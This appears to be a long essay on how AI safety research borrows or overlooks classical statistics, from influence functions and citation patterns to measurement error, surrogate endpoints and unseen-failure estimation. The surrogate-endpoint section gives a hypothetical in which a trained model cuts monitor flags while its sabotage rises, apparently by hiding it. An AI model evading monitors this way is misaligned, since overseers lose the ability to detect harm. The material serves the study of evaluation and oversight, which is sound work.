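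| Instrumental variables, Wright, 1928 | Imitation learning, Swamy and colleagues, 2022 | Borrowed and extended | A stated estimand, in steering experiments | New instruments and tests |
| Item response theory, Rasch, 1960 | Time horizons, METR, 2025 | Borrowed in part | Tools for designing tests | A unit that outsiders understand |
| Difference estimator, Cassel and colleagues, 1976 | Prediction-powered inference, 2023 | Renamed and extended | Theory of how to spend a labelling budget | Medians, regression coefficients and more |
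| Regression to the mean, Galton, 1880s | Regressional Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018 | Renamed | A clear view of which remedy fits | Experiments with a known true objective |

### Formulas without their conditions

In most of these cases, alignment researchers adopted the formula unchanged but missed one of its conditions or known weaknesses. Reward modellers took up the softmax in 2017, and in 2023 Xu and colleagues still had to warn them about an objection Debreu had raised in 1960. Researchers who followed Koh and Liang needed five years to work out what influence functions estimate in a network that has no single minimum.

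The table can't prove that researchers generally adopt formulas more easily than warnings, because people usually notice a match through a shared formula. A warning adopted without its formula probably wouldn't be on the list. But the cases do show that a paper can cite the older work and still leave out its conditions.

One likely reason is that machine learning's usual test, accuracy on data not used for training, often can't detect a missing assumption. Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour equally well until the environment changes, for example when a door is locked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simplest reward model appeared to improve as confounding increased. Copying a formula wrongly will usually produce bad results, but a researcher who forgets an assumption may see nothing unusual until circumstances change.

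### Casper's complaint

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, accused interpretability researchers in the AI safety community of reinventing and renaming other people's work. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects right away instead of reading much.

The main example was what safety researchers call *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. Other deep learning researchers had been studying much the same problem since about 2012 under the name *entanglement*. In 2022 Anthropic researchers reduced it by making neurons in the same layer compete to be active. Casper pointed out that this competition, known as lateral inhibition, was already a familiar remedy.

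In a podcast interview with Casper, Filan objected that the Anthropic paper mentions lateral inhibition, and that one of the original papers on polysemantic neurons discusses entanglement. Casper agreed that the researchers probably knew the earlier work. His complaint was about the wider community, whose members mostly hear about papers from each other and so come to think of one technique as the only one. This claim is weaker than the original but more plausible, and it fits the table better. For instance, Vig and colleagues checked for interactions in 2020, but many people who later used their method didn't.

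Readers of Casper's posts had other objections. Casper had compared explaining a network's mechanism to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program that produces some required behaviour. One reader thought the comparison might be useful but "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another said that reframing an idea can be valuable in itself. A third argued that groups often work on the same topic in different words but duplicate technical work much less often than people think, so a critic should point to the duplicated result.

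That seems a fair standard, and most of Casper's examples don't meet it. They are better evidence that researchers worked on the same problem than that they reached the same result. They also come mostly from deep learning, not statistics. If safety researchers overlooked work in a field as close as deep learning, they may well have overlooked econometrics too, but that would need separate evidence. One reader did make a complaint closer to statistics, that alignment researchers' discussions of causality relied on an old textbook by Judea Pearl and missed most later work.

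### Two communities, one set of methods

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history that makes Casper's account more believable. Researchers who work on language had been publishing studies of the insides of neural networks since 2016, and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. A second community formed around Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while studying image classifiers, where the approach was new. When this community turned to language models in 2021, it began using methods that the language researchers already had.

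Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many established researchers didn't know the newcomers' community was growing, and when its papers began to appear at conferences, they complained on social media that the newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. Popular tutorials made rediscovery more likely by starting their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

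Activation patching is an example of credit getting lost this way. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, one popular guide attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, although Vig's group and Geiger's group had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Meng and colleagues had credited Vig and Pearl, so the mistake originated in the guide. A newcomer starting from the guide would have had to follow the references through two more papers to reach the epidemiologists who distinguished the two indirect effects.

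### Is insularity the cause?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* extends the criticism to all of AI safety. It describes a small community that finds its own funding, trains its own researchers and publishes on its own forums. One reason for publishing on forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too long at the frontier of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues. They typically said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

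Some of Transformer's readers disagreed. One called most of the criticism "a few years out of date", and another said that most graduates of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, now publish at a main conference. A third defended insularity as a drawback that comes with moving quickly.

There is better evidence of a divide within AI research than of one between AI safety and statistics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They measured co-authorship, which doesn't show whether researchers in each field read the other's work.

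Insularity also doesn't explain the two rediscoveries in the table. Ziebart's and Belkin's groups were academics who published in ordinary academic venues, and Ziebart's first paper appeared a decade before the Alignment Forum opened. The forums have sometimes helped. Muehlhauser explained the optimizer's curse on LessWrong in 2011, and in 2019 a commenter on the Alignment Forum spotted the problem with Belkin's curve for decision trees, four years before Curth and colleagues published it. Sending more safety papers to machine learning conferences would mostly get them read by machine learning reviewers, who may not know the econometrics either.

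A lack of outside checking could still partly explain why missing conditions go unnoticed for years. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is small, so the Wilson interval for the true share of papers that cite such a check extends to 28%, and only one person coded the papers.

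### Counting citations

AI researchers tend to cite recent work, as one would expect if they neglect older work. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) studied about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. The table gives the average age, in years, of the works those preprints cited.

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
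| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 |

Nguyen and Eger think that citations get younger in any field that produces new knowledge quickly, so they don't blame neglect of older work. Some arithmetic supports them. The number of machine learning preprints in their data grew about twentyfold over those nine years. If a field always grew at that rate and its researchers cited every existing paper equally often, the average cited work would be only about three years old, which is younger than the average in machine learning.

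Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, reach a less forgiving conclusion from a larger database. Citation of older work has fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language research and 5.5% in machine learning, and they report that the growing number of papers doesn't account for the decline. But they adjust for growth by dividing the average age of cited works by the logarithm of the number of papers. In a growing field, this ratio falls even if the average age stays the same, so it can't rule out growth as the cause. The gap they find between fields is also much smaller, with cited works averaging 9.6 years old in machine learning and 10.4 in economics over 1980–2023.

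Averages like these don't reliably show whether a paper has missed a classic. Suppose a 2022 paper on reward models has 39 references that are on average 5 years old. Adding Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper would raise the average only to 6.6. The mathematics papers that language researchers cite are about 13 years old on average, so these researchers don't seem to avoid old work as such.

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 77,000 language-processing papers and found that 81.8% of their citations went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology. The papers' citation diversity index, which can be read as the chance that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields, fell from 58% in 1980 to 31% in 2022, while the average across other fields rose slowly for most of that period.

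This suggests that distance between fields matters more than the age of a paper. But alignment is only a small part of language research, and none of these studies counted how often alignment researchers cite statistics or econometrics.

### Goals, words and computing power

Earlier work was probably missed more because of different goals than because of bad habits. Abbeel and Ng, for instance, needed a good policy, not the expert's true reward. Ignoring the econometricians' results on identification did machine learning little harm until people hoped to use an inferred reward in a new setting or to treat it as a record of human values.

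Many classical methods were also unsuited to the new problems. Rust's algorithm couldn't handle a national road network, and METR had too few AIs to estimate each task's difficulty well, so even a very well-read researcher would have had to build something new. But these limits don't excuse overlooking the old theorems. Magnac and Thesmar's result about which rewards fit the same behaviour requires no computation, and it applies to a model with 360 million parameters as much as to Rust's model of bus engine replacement.

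Differences in vocabulary make the theorems harder to find, and may be why Xu and colleagues didn't cite the work on mixed logit. But vocabulary can't be the only reason, because alignment researchers used influence functions under their original name and still left out the conditions under which they are valid.

### Borrowing in the other direction

Like alignment researchers, economists and statisticians have been slow to borrow from other fields. Machine learning researchers have used temporal-difference learning since the 1980s, but Adusumilli and Eckardt brought it to dynamic discrete choice in 2025. Breiman complained in 2001 that statisticians ignored useful algorithms from outside their field.

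When economists borrow machine learning methods, they often add back the missing conditions. Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction added the anchor action that the adversarial method lacked, and *Efficient Inference* added valid confidence intervals to flexible machine learning estimates.

This exchange of ideas is also the best argument for tolerating some reinvention. If Ziebart's group had started from Rust's paper, they might have kept the Gumbel shocks and never found the argument from worst-case prediction error. Casper made a similar concession in the interview with Filan. Turing machines and the lambda calculus describe the same class of computations, and computer scientists arguably learned more from having both. But the benefit depends on somebody noticing that the two formalisms are equivalent. Economists and computer scientists worked separately on inferred preferences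 for years before anyone compared their results in detail.

### Can AI find the older work?

AI literature search ought to help most when fields use different terms for the same problem. The survey *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools that take a question in ordinary language and look for papers with a similar meaning, not just the same keywords. A researcher could describe the problem of two near-identical answers without knowing that economists call it the red bus/blue bus problem.

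AI systems may also miss earlier work because of which papers they tend to cite. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which language models strongly favoured recent and highly cited papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) instead finds that models cite older papers than people do, especially when contrasting one work with another, where the difference was about one and a half to three years for five of the six models. Even if that result is right, a preference for slightly older papers wouldn't lead anyone writing in 2023 to work from 1976.

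AI can also reuse earlier work without credit. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research papers and proposals. In 24% of them, the method came entirely or largely from earlier papers that the AI hadn't credited, and those papers' authors confirmed this. Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached, the figure was 36%. The system that produced most of the proposals had a built-in search for similar work, but it rejected only about 1% of the AI's output. The study had no comparison group of human proposals, and the model that wrote most of the AI proposals dates from 2024, so the rate today could be very different.

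Newer checks are much better at recognising a copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, rewrote each of 95 published papers as four new-looking proposals. The hardest kind to detect rebuilt the paper from a different theoretical starting point, much as Ziebart's derivation differs from Rust's. Their system breaks a proposal into claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. It caught 367 of the 380 rewrites. Even if all 13 misses were of the hardest kind, it caught 86% of that kind. It wrongly rejected only 1.5% of 400 ideas that researchers later published in part.

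Checking each claim separately suits the borrowing in the table, where a paper usually takes one piece from an older field and adds something of its own. When Liu and colleagues inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 new proposals, their system kept 91 of them, compared with 76 for the best existing check.

But the search was easy, because the original of each disguised paper was already in a pool of at most 20 candidates, most of them on closely related topics. The experiment didn't test whether a tool could pick a 1976 survey-sampling paper out of millions, which is what someone who has just reinvented the difference estimator needs. Finding the earlier paper also doesn't guarantee that it gets proper credit. *RINI* (2026) studies how an AI describes the contribution of its own proposal after seeing an earlier paper that already establishes part of it, and adds a separate step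 to correct the claims.

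## Classical methods still little used in AI safety research

If AI researchers overlooked useful statistics in the past, they are probably overlooking some now. Fokoué calls causal methods "underutilized" in AI without testing the claim, which anyone could make about a method they like. Under a stricter standard, a method is underused only if it answers a question safety researchers have, a search finds few uses of it, and nothing obvious would stop it from working.

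Searches of recent preprints suggest that AI safety research still makes little use of at least parts of four older literatures: measurement error, sensitivity analysis, surrogate endpoints and the estimation of unseen species. Researchers have already taken up a fifth, generalizability theory. The finding of little use is provisional, because the searches could have missed work that uses other terms.

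### Noisy scores as predictors

Suppose researchers train a probe to read a model's awareness of being tested from its activations, and then use the probe's scores to predict how often the model misbehaves. Let X be the true awareness and W = X + e the score, where e is noise unrelated to anything else. If misbehaviour is Y = bX + U, with U unrelated to X, a regression of Y on W gives

b × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e)).

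Random noise in a score shrinks its estimated effect, which statisticians call *attenuation*. The effect is multiplied by the score's *reliability*, the fraction of its variance that is not noise. If half the variance is noise, a true effect of 10 percentage points will look like 5, however much data the researchers collect. A real warning sign could then seem too weak to act on.

Charles Spearman published a method for correcting correlations for measurement error in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.63. Averaging repeated measurements raises reliability. If one score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four such scores has a reliability of 0.8, provided their errors are independent.

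Most recent uses of these methods are in social science. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had two Anthropic models score occupations and used each model's scores as an instrument for the other's. The estimated effect on wages rose from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper presents this as exactly what attenuation predicts, but its own reliability estimate of 0.88 implies a rise to only 0.091, which leaves almost half of the increase unexplained. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of research interviews, added noise to an AI judge's scores to see how the estimates changed, then extrapolated back to zero noise. The strongest predictor stayed the strongest, but some weaker ones lost statistical significance.

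The closest example in AI research is *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026). Kawada and Kellis used a slope to measure how far a model's initial support for an answer carries over once a tool or a user suggests another. A perfectly rational model would have a slope of 1, but on arithmetic problems they found slopes of 0.20 to 0.65. Noise in the measure of initial support would also push the slope below 1. They read that support directly from the model's probabilities, which at least avoids sampling noise.

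The main obstacle is that researchers must also estimate the reliability. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. Spearman's correction gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of the classes. The largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Li and Ni proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite even when researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs.

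Their alternative corrects only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by cautiously high estimates of them. In a simulation with 500 units, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The method still assumes independent errors. If a judge mistakes polite answers for safe ones, its errors depend on the answers, which no reliability estimate will fix.

### Hidden causes and missing data

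Developers can randomise what happens in a test, but not what users do after release. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 6% of conversations that mention an emergency and 2% of the others. The risk is three times as high, but a hidden confounder, such as the user's intentions, might explain the difference.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong that confounder would have to be. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. In the chatbot example, a confounder could explain the whole difference only if it were at least three times as common in the emergency conversations. A newer measure, the *E-value*, also takes into account how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. For a risk ratio R it is

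R + √(R(R − 1)),

which is 5.4 here. A confounder tied equally strongly to emergencies and to harmful answers would need a risk ratio of at least 5.4 with each.

Paul Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs tests whether a hidden confounder of a given strength could explain a finding. Suppose researchers match each emergency conversation with a similar non-emergency one, and in 60 pairs exactly one of the two turned harmful. In 45 of those pairs, it was the emergency conversation. If a hidden confounder raised the odds of that from even to 1.5 to 1, a split at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 1% of the time. At 2 to 1 the figure is about 11%, so a strong hidden bias could plausibly explain the finding, but a moderate one probably couldn't.

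One search found no paper that applies E-values or Rosenbaum's method to the behaviour of an AI. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), language models compute E-values for four published studies, none of them about AI behaviour. *RAW* (2026) comes closer, since it studies refusals by deployed chatbots. Its treatment variable is a label from an AI judge, so it calculates how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse the sign of each result. It also repeats the analysis with a second judge, which cut the number of treated GPT-4o-mini conversations from 978 to 339. Neither judge's labels showed a clear effect for that model. The main results for several other models kept their signs with the second judge.

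*Partial identification* is a related method that puts bounds on a quantity the data can't determine exactly. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), its formal analysis began with the economist Charles Manski in 1989, although people had been deriving such bounds for more than a century. Suppose a developer finds misbehaviour in 2% of the 90% of conversations it can review, and privacy rules prevent it from reviewing the rest. The overall rate is 1.8% if none of the unreviewed conversations contain misbehaviour and 11.8% if all of them do. Assuming only that misbehaviour is at least as common in the unreviewed conversations as in the reviewed ones raises the lower bound to 2%.

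Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, applied this method to panels of AI graders. Suppose ten graders all flag the same 20% of answers as harmful. They may be right, but it is also possible that no answer is harmful and they all raise the same false alarms, or that every answer is harmful and they all miss the same 80%. The paper proves that without outside information about the graders' errors, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even weak information about the errors narrows this range considerably. If an audit shows that the graders catch at least 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless ones, the formula from disease testing puts the true rate between 16% and 29%.

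The same approach might suit interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Researchers could report what all of those explanations have in common instead of choosing one.

These methods are probably rare mainly because their bounds are wide. For the effect of a cause on a yes-or-no outcome, Manski's bounds without further assumptions always span 100 percentage points, so they always include zero. An experiment is the better choice when researchers can run one. The case for these methods is much stronger when researchers are analyzing records of real use.

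### When a better score means less harm

Safety researchers rarely observe the harm they most want to prevent, so they track a substitute, such as how often a monitor flags a model's actions. Medical researchers call such a substitute a *surrogate endpoint*. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of them were more likely to die. In 1989 a trial found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better health but harms patients.

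In the same year, Ross Prentice proposed judging a surrogate by whether a test for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome. The key condition is that the treatment provides no information about the outcome beyond what the surrogate provides. The table shows how a monitor could fail this condition after a company trains a model to behave better.

| | Before training | After training |
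|---|---|---|
| Runs the monitor flags | 20% | 5% |
| Sabotage in flagged runs | 50% | 50% |
| Sabotage in unflagged runs | 5% | 15% |
| Sabotage in all runs | 14% | 17% |

Flags became much rarer while sabotage increased. A flag still predicts sabotage, but sabotage tripled among unflagged runs, perhaps because the model learned to hide it.

*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that meeting Prentice's condition isn't always enough. Suppose answers that score 1, 2 and 3 are safe 20%, 90% and 95% of the time, whatever model wrote them, so the condition holds. An old model always scores 2, and a new one scores 3 on two thirds of its answers and 1 on the rest. The new model's average score is higher, at 2.33, but only 70% of its answers are safe, compared with 90% of the old model's.

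An alternative is to check whether, across many past changes, those that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. Medical statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies it to changes in AI products and proves that it is logically independent of Prentice's condition, so either can hold without the other.

Measurement error also lowers the observed correlation. In Schultzberg's main example, the squared correlation between true effects on the evaluation and true effects on users is 0.6, but the estimated effects have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the observed squared correlation is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A biased judge can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, and the judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers, 87% of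 the new version's, and 5% of bad answers from either version. The measured effect is then −0.25 percentage points instead of +2.

Schultzberg tested the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using clicks as the outcome and an AI judge's ratings of how informative each headline was. After correction for noise, the squared correlation was just 0.023. The resulting rule would have accepted a headline without an experiment only if its rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale. The test is a good demonstration that the method can reject a bad surrogate, but the result is not very surprising, since informative headlines don't necessarily attract clicks.

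Safety researchers could use the same method to check whether a lower flag rate means less harm. They would need a record of past changes for which both flag rate and harm were measured, and no such record exists for catastrophic harm. Even for milder harms, a developer who starts approving changes based on the flag rate alone stops collecting data on harm, and so may not notice if the monitor has stopped working. Schultzberg recommends running full experiments on a random sample of the approved changes.

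Surrogate methods are beginning to spread in AI evaluation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats AI judges' scores as surrogates that need calibration. Medical statisticians have developed newer methods since Prentice. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers the case where an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome, but a new one measured only the surrogate. A developer who audited an old model but has only monitor scores for a new one is in the same position.

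### Prompts, judges and biased questions

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in scores by source, such as test-takers, questions and judges. Researchers estimate how much variation comes from each source, then use the estimates to predict how precise other test designs would be (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026).

Suppose several judges mark several AI systems on the same questions. Some systems do unusually well on certain questions (a variance of 100, say), some do unusually well with certain judges (4), and the remaining noise has a variance of 200. With q questions and j judges, the error variance in comparing systems is

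100/q + 4/j + 200/(qj).

| Questions | Judges | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.5 |

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that adding three judges to a benchmark that uses AI judges helps more than adding 9,900 questions, because adding questions cannot reduce the part of the error that depends on the judge.

Generalizability theory comes off the list of neglected methods because AI researchers clearly already use it. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to AI and human marking of a Chinese language exam, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used it to separate the effects of models and prompts, and Li and Ni used it to measure how reliable question difficulties are. Few of these uses concern safety.

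Researchers must also decide what to average over. Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points on a science test when the prompt contained no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two results would put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal. They recommend averaging over details that nobody reports, such as the wording of the instructions, but keeping results separate for conditions that people do report, such as the number of examples.

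*Differential item functioning*, a related idea from educational testing, occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. The usual check, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts test-takers into bands by total score, compares the groups' odds of success within each band, and pools the results. For AI, the groups could be model families. A question that is unusually easy for one family might have leaked into its training data, and a question about refusing dangerous requests might test judgement in one family and memorised phrases in another.

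Researchers have begun to use this method as well. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) ran the Mantel–Haenszel test across model families. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared other languages with English and found a significant difference for 48.3% of the MGSM questions tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions tested. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* describes two models whose total scores differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, although each beats the other on one of two reasoning tasks. The main difficulty is finding enough models to test, because a family may contain only a few and models trained on similar data don't count as independent.

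### Failures nobody has seen yet

Red teams try to make a model fail before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because they know they have missed some.

While working on the Enigma code, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts. This chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 500 independent tests reveal 25 types of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 25/500, or 5%, regardless of how many other types appeared more than once.

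To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that a test shows failure type i, and let n be the number of tests.

1. Type i is still unseen after n tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next test shows a new type is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.
2. The expected number of types seen exactly once is n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first.

A 1984 formula by Anne Chao gives a lower limit on the number of unseen types. If 25 types appeared exactly once and 10 appeared exactly twice, the limit is about 25²/(2 × 10) = 31. Ecologists also use *capture–recapture*, which needs two independent searches. If one red team finds 40 types of failure, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain undiscovered. If both teams look in the same places, their lists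 overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any mix of common and rare types. For 500 tests, it guarantees only that the 5% estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence. The typical error is smaller, but a developer who needs a tighter guarantee must run more tests or use a better method.

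Software testers used these methods before AI safety researchers did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' estimators to *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Turing's idea to estimate how often a deployed AI system will encounter conditions that its data barely cover.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address when to stop testing. Developers want to check the results as they go, but ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The paper's method instead tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure is below 5%. In the boldest version, each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure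 multiplies it by 0.05. If the true chance is 5% or more, the bets don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore stop once the gambler has $20. This takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure, only three more than a fixed-size test would need. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points because early tests usually turn up many new failures.

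They tried this on about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 types. Over 3,000 sampled sessions, their upper limit was tighter than the usual ones based on Turing's estimate, and in 97.3% of trials it never fell below the true value. To get the limit below 10%, a version that relies mostly on cheap, imperfect labels needed 896 ground-truth labels (those treated as correct) instead of 3,045, but almost three times as many sessions. The limit depends on how developers group failures, since broad categories leave fewer types to discover. It also ignores severity, so one unseen failure in 10,000 sessions counts the same whether it misnames a file or deletes a company's database.

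*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses behaviours that developers can already name but that are too rare to show up in tests. It measures how likely each of many queries is to produce the behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast the risk at the scale of real use.

The biggest obstacle for Turing's estimate is that good testers adapt. Suppose a red team reproduces each of the 25 failures it has seen only once. It has now run 525 tests, and no type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops from 5% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about the failures it hasn't found. Testers also get better at finding failures as they learn what works. Böhme found in 2018 that the estimators did reasonably well even for a fuzzer that adapts. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the standard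 estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and that reaching the intended level of safety might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

Li and colleagues can correct for adaptive testing if they know how much more likely each task was in testing than it will be in real use. An automated system can record those probabilities, but a person inventing jailbreaks can't. A developer could instead let the red team search freely and base the estimate on a separate random sample of ordinary requests. That estimate would describe ordinary users but would be little guide to determined attackers, since, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes, such estimates cover only attackers with no more resources than the tester.
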